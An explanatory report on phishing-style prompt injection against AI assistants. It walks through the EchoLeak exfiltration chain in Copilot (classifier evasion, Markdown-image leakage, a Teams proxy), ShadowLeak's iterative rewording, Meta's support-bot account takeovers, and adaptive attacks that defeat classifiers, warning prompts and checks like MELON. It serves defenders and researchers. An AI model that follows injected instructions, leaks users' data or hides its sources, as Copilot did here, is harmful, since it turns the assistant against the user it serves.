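# Phishing-style manipulation of AI assistants: how far it can be prevented, and how vendors handle reported flaws

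## What is phishing-style manipulation of an AI assistant?

An AI assistant, often called an agent, uses a language model to read data and take actions for a user through software tools. It may sort mail, search the web, open files, fill in forms or send messages. Phishing-style manipulation means deceiving such an assistant with content that looks like a legitimate message or request, as a phishing email deceives a person. The content can arrive in an email, a calendar invitation, a shared document or a web page. The attacker only needs a way to put text where the assistant will read it, and does not need a password or access to the victim's computer.

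### One stream of text

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and writes a reply by repeatedly predicting the next token. On its own it cannot open a mailbox. A developer turns it into an assistant by adding ordinary software that combines the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), a description of the available tools, and the user's request into one long text. The model's reply may answer the user or call a tool, for instance to fetch today's messages. If it calls a tool, the software runs it, adds the result to the end of the text and gives the full text back to the model. The US standards agency NIST (2025) describes agents in terms of this loop. After a few rounds, the text contains the words of the developer, the user, the model and any strangers whose emails the assistant has opened.

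Developers use special markers to label the parts of a model's input, such as the user's turn or a tool's output, and train the model to give each part a different authority. The system prompt takes priority over the user, and the model should treat text from a tool as information, never as instructions. But the labels are also input, and no component of an ordinary language model uses them to block a sentence from influencing what comes next.

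Developers have largely eliminated a similar flaw in older software, called SQL injection. An attacker types a database command into a web form that expects, say, a surname, and the database executes it. NIST compares prompt injection to SQL injection because instructions and data share a channel in both. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published in December 2025, David C accepts the comparison but thinks it gives people false hope. Programmers prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which send the command and the surname separately so that the database can never execute the surname. Language models have no equivalent, because they only ever predict the next token. In David C's example, a candidate hides a line in a CV telling a recruiter's CV-scoring tool to approve it. David C argues that developers may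 never be able to fully prevent such attacks and should plan on that basis.

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) measures how much models rely on the labels that mark who is speaking. The researchers put identical passages of web text under different labels and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell from the model's internal activity which label a passage carried. Because the passages were identical, the probe could learn only the label's effect on that activity. The researchers then relabelled real users' messages from chat logs as tool output. The probe still identified them as user text, with an average probability between 76% and 88% across four models. The models seem to infer who is speaking largely from how the text sounds.

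This matters for behaviour too. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out a private file, the success rate was 2% in the group where the probe found the least confusion and 70% in the group where it found the most. The four probed models are smaller than the leading commercial ones, so these figures are not estimates for today's best assistants. But they do explain why a marker that outsiders cannot forge gives so little protection, since an attacker can sound like the user instead of forging it.

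Researchers are trying to strengthen the labels. *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) divides the input into typed blocks, using delimiters from a reserved part of the model's vocabulary that no combination of ordinary characters can produce. A separate execution block specifies which instruction to carry out and on which data, and everything entered as data is to be treated as material to read, however it is phrased. This separates instructions from data more cleanly than role labels do. An outsider cannot forge the delimiters, but the model follows the separation only because it was trained to. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) similarly rates the delimiters, role labels and warnings already in use as good engineering practice, not as a hard security boundary.

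### Who attacks, and who suffers

Security researchers call it indirect prompt injection when a third party places instructions in content that an assistant reads. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the idea when companies had just begun to attach chatbots to search engines and most people assumed that the attacker was whoever typed the prompt. Greshake and colleagues showed that text on a web page, invisible to a human visitor, could steer Microsoft's Bing Chat when the chatbot read the page. They also warned that a personal assistant that reads email, holds private data and sends mail could pass the injected instructions on to the next mailbox, like a computer worm.

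In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user. The best-known example is the jailbreak, in which a user tries to make a model break its own rules, perhaps to obtain instructions for something dangerous. A successful jailbreak gives the user what they wanted, and any harm falls on other people or on the vendor's reputation. In indirect injection, the attacker is an outsider, and NIST notes that the person harmed is often the user.

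Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", has seen people apply it to jailbreaks ever since. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), he argues that developers who confuse the two tend to think the problem is a chatbot embarrassing its vendor by giving out a napalm recipe, and so conclude that it doesn't concern them. Even specialists use the terms inconsistently. Ye and colleagues, for example, count a jailbreak as prompt injection if the user imitates a higher authority, such as the system prompt. The difference also affects how a vendor can respond, since it can close the account of a user who keeps attempting jailbreaks, but the sender of a hostile email may not have an account.

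### From a bad summary to a stolen account

A hostile sentence that reaches an assistant does damage only if the attacker can also get the assistant to take a harmful action. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes this with two terms from conventional security engineering. A source is a way for an outsider to influence the assistant, such as an email. A sink is a capability that does harm once the assistant is under that influence, such as sending a message or following a link.

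Willison's "lethal trifecta" applies a similar idea to data theft. The three parts are access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. An assistant that combines them can follow a stranger's instructions to secretly send private data to an outsider, which is called exfiltration. Removing any one of the three prevents the theft. In *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, Willison considers the ability to send data out the easiest part to remove without making the assistant far less useful.

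Consider a request that an office worker might make every morning: summarise my inbox. Suppose that one of today's messages comes from an attacker.

If the assistant can only read the mailbox and print a summary, the attacker can still distort the summary. It might omit a warning from the bank or list a false invoice near the top as urgent. This matters because people may trust a calm paraphrase from their own assistant more than they would have trusted the original email.

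An assistant that can also open web pages has the full trifecta. A web address can carry data to whoever runs the site, so loading a page can send a customer's name or a contract price to the attacker. Even without a browsing tool, the same leak can occur if the chat window loads images from outside addresses. This happened in EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that Willison (2025) classed as another case of the trifecta in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*.

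If the assistant can send mail, an attacker can make it forward whole messages or write to the user's colleagues under a name they trust. If it can also delete mail, the attacker can use it to help hide the traces. In Willison's example, the assistant forwards password-reset messages to a stranger and then deletes them from the inbox. The harm extends beyond email because whoever holds a reset link can often take over the account it belongs to. If the assistant can also change account settings or buy things, the attacker can do these things through it without first taking over an account.

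An assistant with broad permissions has standing access to several private sources and to actions such as sending, buying, deleting or changing accounts. A single email could then reach all of these sinks. Some of them can cause harm without the full trifecta. For example, deleting an archive requires no channel to the outside, and the loss may be as bad as a theft.

David C suggests estimating the worst case by imagining that the attacker has direct access to the assistant's tools. David C also passes on a rule from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model's privileges should drop to those of the party whose information it is processing. In an inbox, this rule would leave the assistant with almost no tools as soon as it opened a stranger's message. That would be safe, but it would severely limit a product that people buy to handle their mail. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt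 injections* has less strict advice for users, which is to give the assistant only the access that the task requires and to make specific requests. If a user asks the assistant to go through the mail and do whatever seems necessary, hidden instructions can more easily pass as part of the task.

### Attacks that read like office mail

The first injections could be as simple as editing a Wikipedia article to include a direct order to any AI system that visited it, and models not trained to resist such tricks would often comply. By March 2026, in OpenAI's experience, the most effective real attacks increasingly resembled social engineering, which manipulates people through false pretexts and commonly takes the form of phishing.

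The company's example is a 2025 email that read like a colleague's friendly follow-up to a meeting about a reorganisation, with a short list of errands. One errand concerned an employee's name and address. According to the email, the recipient's assistant was authorised to find these details in the mailbox and submit them to what sounded like a compliance service. The service belonged to the attacker. In testing, the email worked 50% of the time when the user asked ChatGPT to research the day's mail for information about a process for new employees.

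The researchers who reported it worked for the security company Radware. Radware's *ShadowLeak* (2025) also gives a success rate of roughly half, but for a simple version, and reports that results improved considerably once the message conveyed urgency and the destination looked more official. The 50% is a rough figure, because neither company gives the number of runs and the wording that OpenAI quotes resembles Radware's later versions more than a simple one. The improvement is clearer than the exact rates. In Radware's technical account of *ShadowLeak*, the assistant refused the first, blunt attempts outright. The researchers kept the same goal and the same product but revised their message after each refusal, and the final version worked every time in repeated tests. OpenAI has since fixed the flaw.

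OpenAI argues from cases like this that a filter scanning incoming content for malicious instructions would find little in a polite work email. To recognise the fraud, it would need information showing that the meeting never took place or that the firm has no such compliance service. This amounts to detecting a lie, often without the context needed. OpenAI therefore compares the assistant to a customer-service worker who can issue refunds. Some callers will lie and some lies will succeed, so the employer caps the refunds. OpenAI's Safe Url check applies the same reasoning to data being sent to third parties.

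OpenAI bases its claim about a trend on its own view of attacks and supports it with one worked example and no counts. It also reports that most of the attempts it knows of against ChatGPT fail because the model refuses. The two statements are compatible, because if training defeats the crude attacks, the ones that still work will be the persuasive ones, whether or not attackers in general have become more subtle.

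Attacks on assistants differ from ordinary phishing in some ways. Unlike an assistant, an employee who doubts an email can phone the supposed sender. A phishing email also has to deceive a human reader, whereas the text in Radware's attack could be invisible to the mailbox's owner, who only had to ask for a summary. Researchers call such an attack zero-click because the victim does nothing beyond using the assistant normally. An attacker can also test the message on their own account until it works, as Radware's team did.

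### The vocabulary of reporting a flaw

Researchers who find a weakness of this kind usually follow coordinated disclosure, which means they report it privately to the vendor and publish after a fix or an agreed deadline. Many vendors pay for reported flaws through a bug bounty, and OpenAI's rewards the discovery of new injection paths. An advisory is a vendor's public notice that describes a flaw, whom it affected and what to do about it. Most assistants run on the vendor's own computers, so the vendor can often repair a flaw with a server-side fix, which users don't need to install and may never notice.

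A CVE, short for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, is a public identifier that security tools use to track one vulnerability. EchoLeak's is CVE-2025-32711. A severity score, commonly from 0 to 10, estimates how serious a flaw is, based on how easily an attacker can exploit it and how much damage would follow. Security teams use it to decide what to repair first.

This vocabulary was developed for conventional software and fits prompt injection imperfectly. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) advise the organisations that assign identifiers not to treat the bypass of an "inherently imperfect" detection technique as a vulnerability, unless the technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific fault. A reworded email that gets past an injection filter looks much like such a bypass. But the same attack can also depend on a missing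 check on where the assistant may send data, which looks like an ordinary vulnerability.

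## How does one message turn an assistant against its user?

In January 2025, security researchers told Microsoft that a single email could make its workplace assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot, pass a company's private data to an outsider. They named the flaw EchoLeak, and Microsoft fixed it before any known attack. In spring 2026, attackers took over thousands of Instagram accounts by asking Meta's support chatbot for access. The Instagram method took almost none of the expert work needed to exploit EchoLeak, largely because different parts of the two systems failed.

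Some parts of an assistant are trained models, including the language model and any classifier that screens its input. Rewording a message can change how these models respond. Other parts are ordinary software that applies the same rule every time, such as a filter that deletes links or a check that an email address belongs to an account. Microsoft (2025) similarly distinguishes probabilistic defences, which make an attack less likely to succeed, from deterministic ones, which can guarantee that a particular attack fails.

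### EchoLeak: from the inbox into the answer

When an employee asks Copilot a question, it first searches the mail, files, internal sites and Teams chats that the employee can open. It then adds the most relevant passages to the model's input, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Outsiders who cannot question Copilot can still add text to the mail it searches by emailing an employee. The researchers, who worked for a startup called Aim Security, spent about three months reverse engineering the product, as Goldman (2025) reported in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*.

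Their email first had to pass a classifier that Microsoft had trained to catch prompt injections. According to Aim Labs (2025), the startup's research group, addressing the instructions to the human recipient and never mentioning AI was enough to get past it. This was a failure of the model. Such classifiers learn from examples, and good collections of real injections are scarce. More examples might not have helped much, since a lot of legitimate office email also asks its recipient to do things.

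The email then stayed in the mailbox until Copilot retrieved it as relevant to a user's question. Search systems of this type commonly convert each passage into numbers that represent its meaning, like a position on a map, and return the passages closest to the question. A short email has one position and turns up for few questions. The researchers therefore wrote a long one and presented each part as a guide to a common office topic, such as leaves of absence or onboarding, with the instructions repeated in every part. In their tests, Copilot retrieved the email for questions on various topics. They did not know how Copilot's search works, so their explanation of why this worked is partly a guess.

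Copilot's search put a stranger's email into the same input as the company's internal documents, so the attacker didn't have to break any protection at this stage. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), which reconstructs the attack from public material, classes this as a breach of least privilege, the rule that each part of a system should have only the access it needs. The weakness was in the design of the ordinary software, which could have recorded where each passage came from and kept outside mail away from questions about internal matters.

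Goldman's article describes Copilot as scanning mail in the background. In the researchers' more detailed account, Copilot retrieves the email when the user asks an ordinary question, though the attack still counts as zero-click.

Once the email was in the input, the model followed the email's instructions to pick out the most sensitive information in that input and write it into a web address. This was the central model failure, because the model's training should have led it to treat the email as material to read. The attacker could reach only what was in the model's input at that moment, but this could include the earlier conversation and any documents Copilot had just fetched.

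Aim Labs calls this an "LLM scope violation", meaning that untrusted text directs the model to trusted data without the user's consent. The group argues that a precise name helps engineers defend against the specific flaw, as "stack overflow" did for one kind of memory error. Willison considers it ordinary prompt injection and sees no need for a new name.

Copilot also failed to list the email as a source. It normally lists the sources of an answer, which might have alerted a careful user, but the email instructed its "recipient" not to refer to it, supposedly for compliance reasons.

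### From the answer to the attacker

Copilot could not send email on its own, so the data had to leave through the answer on the user's screen. The protections that failed after this step were all ordinary software.

Microsoft had anticipated that an attacker might put a link in Copilot's answer, so Copilot deleted links to outside sites. But Markdown, the notation chatbots use to format text, has more than one way to write a link, and the filter caught the common form but missed another. With this gap alone, the attacker still needed the user to click the link.

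Images removed the need for a click, because a browser fetches an image as soon as it displays the page. The filter had the same gap for images as for links, so the researchers could get Copilot to include an image whose address contained the stolen data, and the browser would try to load it.

The browser had one more protection, a content security policy, which lists the sites from which a page may load images. The list included many of Microsoft's own services but not the attacker's server, so the researchers looked for a listed service that would fetch an outside address on request. They found one in SharePoint, but it worked only if the victim had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. Another, in Microsoft Teams, did not require this. The browser contacted Teams, which the policy allowed, and Teams contacted the attacker's server using an address that contained the data.

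Adir Gruss, Aim Security's cofounder, told Goldman that Microsoft had tried to block such attacks at several points and failed because AI is unpredictable and there are many ways in. Unpredictability explains the first half of the chain better than the second, where the link filter and the image policy worked exactly as Microsoft had written them. The researchers found cases that those rules did not cover.

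### Dates and severity

The researchers reported the flaw in January 2025. According to Gruss, Microsoft tried a first fix in April and found further problems in May. Reddy and Gujral date Microsoft's completed server-side fix to the same month, and it required no action from customers. Microsoft and the researchers both published on 11 June. Gruss considered five months very long for such a repair and attributed the delay partly to the flaw's novelty, since it took time to involve the right teams at Microsoft and explain the problem to them.

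Microsoft said the flaw had not affected any customers. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a copy of the public record, includes an assessment by the US cybersecurity agency CISA that lists no exploitation. Outsiders depend heavily on Microsoft's statement because the company runs the service and was far better placed than anyone else to look for signs of an attack.

Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, which counts as critical, while NIST rated it 7.5, which counts as high, in its National Vulnerability Database. Both gave the loss of confidential data the highest rating. Unlike NIST, Microsoft also judged that the damage could spread beyond the vulnerable component and that an attacker could alter some data.

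It is also unclear whether customers could have protected themselves. Aim Labs knew of no administrator setting that would have stopped the attack. But according to Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users*, Gruss said the default configuration left most organisations exposed, which suggests that some other configuration was safer. Administrators can restrict which files Copilot can use, and that would have reduced what an attacker could steal, even if the email still worked.

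### Which links a vendor can repair

EchoLeak needed every step, so blocking any one of them would have stopped this version. Some fixes would have lasted longer than others. Microsoft can train its classifier to catch the researchers' email, but the next attacker can phrase the request differently, and nobody can list all the ways to ask a colleague for something. Markdown, by contrast, has only a few ways to write a link, so once Microsoft knows which one it missed, it can block it permanently.

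Microsoft set out roughly this strategy a month after the disclosure. It expects some injections to get past its classifiers and tries to design its products so that a successful injection does no harm. Where it can't rule out harm, it asks the user to approve the action. In Outlook, for example, Copilot can draft a message but the user has to send it.

EchoLeak shows that a deterministic defence guarantees only what its rule covers, so somebody has to anticipate each case. Microsoft writes that when a researcher reports a flaw, it fixes the flaw and looks for variants. It gives the example of an earlier leak through images in Copilot-style products, which the researcher Johann Rehberger found. In EchoLeak, the data also left through an image, written in a form that the filter did not cover.

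Reddy and Gujral made a table of which defences should stop which steps. They expect a strict image policy or a list of approved addresses to prevent the zero-click leak, and they expect labels that separate trusted from untrusted text to fail. Their predictions fit the argument above, but they relied on public descriptions and ran no experiments. They also write that EchoLeak would fail "by design" if Copilot never used outside email to answer questions about internal projects. This conflicts with their table, which marks a very similar measure as unable to stop the leak. The text seems right about this attack, because an email that Copilot never retrieves cannot influence the answer.

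Blocking the routes for leaking data also leaves the model as easy to fool as before, so an email could still distort Copilot's answers. Gruss thinks a lasting solution requires redesigning either the models or the applications around them to separate trusted instructions from untrusted data.

### The Instagram takeovers

Meta began testing an AI support assistant in December 2025 and released it widely on Facebook and Instagram on 19 March 2026. Meta's *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* (2025), updated for the release, lists resetting a password among the actions the assistant can take for a user. Meta's product page also lists changing contact details and helping people regain access to an account. Meta had also started offering the assistant to people who could not log in, beginning with some cases in the United States and Canada.

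Someone locked out of an account cannot prove who they are by logging in. A recovery tool therefore has to accept requests about an account from a person who has not yet shown that they own it, and the proof must come from somewhere else. Usually, the company sends a reset link to the email address on file, where only the owner should be able to read it.

Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, explains what went wrong. A user could ask the tool to send a reset link to an email address. The system should have refused if that address differed from the one on the account, but a bug in what Meta calls a separate code path kept it from checking this properly. Anyone could therefore name an account, supply their own address and receive the link.

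Krebs on Security (2026) described a video of the method that attackers posted on the messaging service Telegram. The attacker connected through a server near the account owner's usual location, started a password reset and asked the assistant to link the account to a new email address. A one-time code then arrived at that address. The false location may have helped the attacker pass automatic checks, since Meta had said in December that its systems were getting better at recognising familiar places and devices. *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* describes a video seen by 404 Media in which the attacker supplied a username and a new address and asked the assistant to link them, without hidden text or an elaborate story.

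The attackers took over the dormant Obama White House account and the accounts of the cosmetics retailer Sephora and the US Space Force's chief master sergeant. They posted pro-Iranian images on some accounts and claimed to have seized short usernames worth more than half a million dollars in total. People who lost accounts told 404 Media that they had no way to reach a human at Meta. The company did not know what personal information the attackers had read, but whoever controlled an account could see its private messages, contact details and linked services.

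Meta reported that 20,225 people were affected in a filing with Maine's attorney general, according to *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, published by this week in security. The true number may be lower. In the Nebraska letter, Meta describes its count of 37 people in that state as an upper bound, because some of them may have used the tool to recover their own accounts. The total is presumably an upper bound for the same reason.

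The method spread publicly on 31 May and 1 June, but the Maine filing dates the start of the abuse to about 17 April. The flaw may have been known even earlier, since Tangermann (2026) reports in *Meta’s AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access* that Telegram messages reviewed by 404 Media suggested it had existed for several months.

Meta disabled the tool on 31 May, the day it discovered the abuse, but attackers had already had about six weeks to exploit it. Meta also cancelled the outstanding reset links and made the owners of affected accounts verify themselves before they could log in again. Its letter to Nebraska followed on 5 June. The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* cites reports that attacks continued after Meta announced it had fixed the flaw.

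### Did anyone trick the chatbot?

Most headlines described attackers talking the chatbot into giving up accounts. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at Lumen's Black Lotus Labs, told Krebs on Security that AI bots are as eager to help as human support staff and as open to persuasion. Meta gave almost the opposite account in its letter, saying that the tool "functioned as intended" and that the fault was elsewhere.

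Willison (2026), in *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*, thinks the case hardly counts as prompt injection. He blames Meta for connecting a support bot to account recovery in a way that allowed one-step takeovers. The evidence supports his main point, since the attackers did not need to override the chatbot's instructions. Helping someone with a new email address was close to its normal job. The case also fits neither of the usual categories well. The attacker was the chatbot's user, as in a jailbreak, but the victim was the owner of an account the attacker had merely named.

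Meta's defence covers only which component failed. The missing check may have been in separate code, but Meta decided to let a chatbot start a password reset for people who had not logged in, and it released the product without making sure that the check worked.

### Wording and permissions

The first half of EchoLeak depended mostly on wording. The researchers had to find phrases that the classifier would pass, the search would retrieve and the model would follow. In the Instagram case, the attacker could type what a genuine customer would type after losing access to an old mailbox. Only the claim to own the account was false, so a filter for hostile wording would have found nothing. Even a model that never obeyed an injected instruction could not have detected the false claim from the message alone. It would have needed the address on file, and ordinary software compares addresses more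 reliably than a model does.

The assistants' permissions differed just as much. Copilot could read widely but had no direct way to send data to an outsider, so the researchers had to build one from a formatting gap and a forgotten service. Meta's assistant could already reset passwords, which was what the attackers wanted. Only one check kept it from doing this for a stranger instead of the account's owner, and when that check failed, the attackers didn't need to combine several flaws.

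The long chain of steps is only partly reassuring, because an attacker has to discover it just once. CISA's assessment of EchoLeak lists the attack as automatable, and anyone who had the researchers' attack email before the fix could have sent it to many companies.

The Instagram accounts that survived had two-factor authentication, a protection outside the conversation that requires a second proof, such as a code from the owner's phone. Attackers could request a reset for these accounts but could not get in, as Engadget reported in *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers*. Krebs on Security judged that even a code sent by text message, the weakest form Instagram offers, would probably have been enough. Meta promised to repair the address check before relaunching the tool. If the repaired check works, it will stop this attack however the request is worded.

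## How often do added protections fail when an attack is reworded?

The EchoLeak researchers got past Microsoft's injection classifier by changing whom their email appeared to address. Tests since October 2025 suggest such bypasses are typical. In the largest test, attackers who could keep rewriting their attacks defeated most of the protections in more than 90% of scenarios. Attackers with fewer tries and less information succeeded much less often, but they still broke protections that had stopped every attack in a fixed set.

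Developers can attach these protections to an existing model without redesigning the assistant around it. A warning prompt either tells the model to distrust outside text or restates the user's request after that text. Classifiers are smaller models that estimate whether a passage contains an injection, and filters delete passages that look suspicious. Fine-tuning trains the main model further on examples of attacks so that it learns to ignore them.

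### What a fixed test measures

Many of the tests use AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates a bank, a travel service, an office and a Slack workspace. The assistant gets an ordinary task, such as paying a bill, and some of the material it reads contains an attacker's message with a different goal. A program then checks whether the assistant did what the attacker wanted. Unless stated otherwise, the success rates below are the share of test scenarios in which it did. AgentDojo comes with a few ready-made attack messages, which are called static attacks because nobody rewrites them to suit the protection being tested.

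A protection can pass a static test by learning what the few attack messages in it look like. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes an example with PIGuard, a classifier that the researchers used to score each sentence and delete the suspicious ones. A user asked the assistant to pay a bill that an attacker had altered to redirect the money. PIGuard deleted almost all of the ready-made attack, an urgent message claiming to come from the user. The rewritten attack gave no orders and looked like the payment details on any invoice, so PIGuard let it through and the assistant paid the attacker.

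Sometimes a protection looks effective because the model already resists the attack. With no added protection, AgentDojo's standard attack succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 in only 0.3% of scenarios, so any protection added to that model would have looked almost perfect. He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AttriGuard*, suspect that recent models were trained on the well-known attack messages. According to *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), leading models have saturated the static benchmarks since autumn 2025.

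Even a fair static test would not measure how much an attacker gains by trying again. Suppose a protection blocks 99 of every 100 ways to phrase an attack. An attacker who sends one fixed message will almost certainly fail, but one who tries 300 random phrasings has about a 95% chance that at least one works. A real attacker can improve those odds by studying each failure.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *PIPETTE* that researchers call an attack adaptive in two senses. The attacker may know how the protection works, or may be able to query the assistant repeatedly and revise the message each time. Some tests give the attacker only one of these advantages, which makes a large difference to the results.

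### Twelve protections against a persistent attacker

In October 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations published attacks on 12 protections, for most of which the originally reported attack success rates were near zero (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025, *The Attacker Moves Second*). They tuned known search methods to each protection and gave them plenty of computing power.

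Their automated attacks repeat four steps. The attacking program proposes some wordings, scores how well each one worked, selects the most promising and uses them to write the next batch. In one version, a language model does the rewriting while a second model comments on each attempt. In another, the researchers also train the attacking model on its own results to improve its proposals. They set no tight limit on computing because they wanted to know whether a protection could be broken at all, however much computing that took.

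The adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both of the warning prompts, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, although static attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time. Spotlighting marks off part of the input with delimiters and tells the model how to treat it, while Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside text. One successful message presented the attacker's task as a step the assistant had to complete before it could do the user's task. Repeating the user's request doesn't help against this, because the assistant treats the attacker's task as part of that request.

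Fine-tuning models to resist injections did no better. The attack success rate against MetaSecAlign, a model trained this way, rose from 2% with static attacks to 96% with adaptive ones. StruQ, an earlier method of the same kind, failed in every case the researchers tried, often because the attack imitated a message from the system's developer.

Results varied slightly more for classifiers. The search succeeded more than 90% of the time against Protect AI's detector, Meta's PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor, and 71% of the time against PIGuard. The researchers fed each classifier's confidence score back to the search, information an outsider would seldom get. Many of the successful messages contained nothing obviously harmful, so a classifier could have caught them only by also blocking a lot of legitimate text. Combining several detectors did not stop the attacks either.

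Two other protections relied on a secret. MELON runs the assistant a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless request for a summary. If the assistant makes the same tool calls, they probably came from the outside text. The search succeeded 76% of the time without information about this check. With that information, it found messages that had no harmful effect during the second run, and it succeeded 95% of the time. Data Sentinel, which tests whether outside text can distract a model from repeating a secret key, failed in every case.

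The remaining two protections, RPO and Circuit Breakers, defend against jailbreaks. They also fell, with success rates of 96% or more.

These percentages can't be used to rank the protections, because Nasr and colleagues largely kept the test that each protection's developers had used, so the tasks, models and definitions of success differ. But the same thing happened across very different designs, and later researchers took notice. Damianakis and Psounis (2026) write in *AutoPI* that the research community now agrees on adaptive testing, and they quote Anthropic's warning that fixed sets of known attacks "can provide a false sense of security".

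Few criminals have the resources of three leading AI companies, so the 90% figure does not predict how often real attacks will succeed. But persistence takes few resources, as Radware showed by repeatedly revising its ShadowLeak email. Nasr and colleagues still recommend detectors as one layer of defence, because these are easy to install and stop some unsophisticated attacks.

### Smaller searches in 2026

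AutoDojo gives the attacker far less to work with. The attacker does not know which protection is in place or what the user will ask. It sees only how many times each message worked, and it has six rounds to improve. In each round, a language model studies the ranking of earlier messages, guesses why some did better and writes one new message. That message has to work for many different user requests, as a hostile review on a hotel's web page would.

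Ma and colleagues tested ten protections under these conditions. PIGuard had blocked every static attack on an assistant that used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, but the rewritten attacks succeeded in 28.0% of scenarios. The success rate rose from 12.6% to 33.4% against DataFilter, a language model that removes injections from text, and from 7.2% to 15.4% against Protect AI's detector. Five protections had kept the static attack's success rate close to zero on this model, and the rewritten attacks succeeded more often against all of them except Progent, which restricts the assistant's tool calls instead of judging text.

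The protections look worse on GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model, than on newer models. On Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-v4-Pro, PIGuard again blocked every static attack, and the rewritten attacks succeeded in 4.6% and 8.2% of scenarios, respectively. A model that resists more attacks by itself can stop some of those the classifier misses.

Developers can't simply make the classifiers stricter, because they already remove too much. With PIGuard or Protect AI's detector, every model completed a quarter to a half fewer ordinary tasks. In tests with no attacker, DeepSeek-v4-Pro completed 89.5% of its tasks without PIGuard and 54.4% with it. On a second benchmark, with more open-ended tasks, two models completed only 1.7% of tasks when using Protect AI's detector. *MetaPI* (2026) reports the same conflict between security and usefulness in another set of adaptive tests, where no protection did well on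 both.

On GPT-4o-mini with PIGuard, the rewritten attacks also succeeded more often when the user left the action to outside content, for instance by asking the assistant to do everything on a to-do list. They succeeded in 54.2% of these scenarios, compared with 17.3% of those where the user had spelled out the action and its details. The 54.2% figure is imprecise because it comes from only 24 scenarios built on four requests, but the explanation for the difference is convincing. If the assistant has been told to follow a list, an attacker can add an item to it without writing anything that looks like an injection.

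Warning prompts did better in another 2026 benchmark, *INFUSE*, which covers 19 models and 41,824 attack runs. Stronger instructions to the model were the most effective single protection, although they affected some models' usefulness more than others. Classifiers designed for chat safety transferred poorly to hostile text in an assistant's environment. The result for warning prompts is compatible with their failure in October 2025, because the best available protection against a broad set of attacks can still fail against someone who keeps rewriting an attack to get past it.

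### Why the failure rates differ so much

*SIEVE* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports the smallest increase in attack success after rewording. The attacker knew, among other things, the user's task, the protection's scoring rules and how it had handled the original attack. But the attacker could rewrite each message only once and could change only its wording, not the action it aimed for. The success rate rose from 5.94% to 7.5%, or from 19 to 24 of 320 attacks. For the most effective of eight attack types, it rose from 17.5% to 22.5%.

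He, Zhu and colleagues adapted the search method of Nasr and colleagues, gave it details of how each protection worked and allowed it 200 tries in each of 61 scenarios. The table shows some of their results alongside those of the other studies.

| Protection | Static attack | Rewritten attack | What the attacker had | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard, on GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 28.0% | Six rounds, no knowledge of the protection or the user's request | Ma and colleagues |
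| PIGuard, on Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% | 4.6% | The same | Ma and colleagues |
| PIGuard, on Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.9% | 52.5% | 200 tries per scenario, knowledge of both | He, Zhu and colleagues |
| MELON, on Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% | 82.0% | The same | He, Zhu and colleagues |
| AttriGuard, on Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% | 6.6% | The same | He, Zhu and colleagues |
| MetaSecAlign | 2% | 96% | A large search | Nasr and colleagues |
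| SIEVE, on DeepSeek V4 Pro | 5.94% | 7.5% | One rewrite, knowledge of both | Liang and colleagues |

A larger search budget helps attackers only modestly, and most of their successes come early. When He, Zhu and colleagues raised the limit from 200 tries to 500, the success rate rose from 52.5% to 57.4% against PIGuard and from 82.0% to 90.2% against MELON, but did not change against AttriGuard. In AutoDojo, doubling the rounds from six to twelve raised the rate against PIGuard from 28.0% to 30.8%.

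The two Gemini results for PIGuard show this most clearly. In the 200-try search, half of the successful attacks needed fewer than five tries, so the attacker succeeded in about a quarter of the scenarios that quickly. AutoDojo's attacker had succeeded in fewer than one in twenty after six rounds. The number of tries cannot explain most of that gap, though the studies also used somewhat different selections of AgentDojo tasks. What the attacker knew, especially about the user's request, probably explains most of it. AutoDojo's attacker needed one message that would work for many requests, while the attacker in the 200-try search could tailor a message to each.

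Knowing more about a protection does not always help an attacker. It clearly helped against MELON, whose check depends on the attacker not expecting it. But when Ma and colleagues gave their attacking model PIGuard's scores and the reason for each failure, its success rate fell from 28.0% to 23.4%. The model focused on getting past the PIGuard classifier, and its messages became less persuasive to the assistant.

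The type of protection also matters. Four protections that faced the same 200-try search on Gemini had failure rates between 6.6% and 82.0%. PIGuard checks the text the assistant reads. AttriGuard checks the action the assistant is about to take by rerunning that step with a version of the outside text that is much less able to work as an instruction. If the assistant no longer tries to take the action, the outside text probably caused it, however it was worded. SIEVE also checks actions. It works out from the user's request which tool calls to expect and where their details should come from, and ordinary code approves the calls that match. A language model judges the rest, so rewording can affect only that part of the check.

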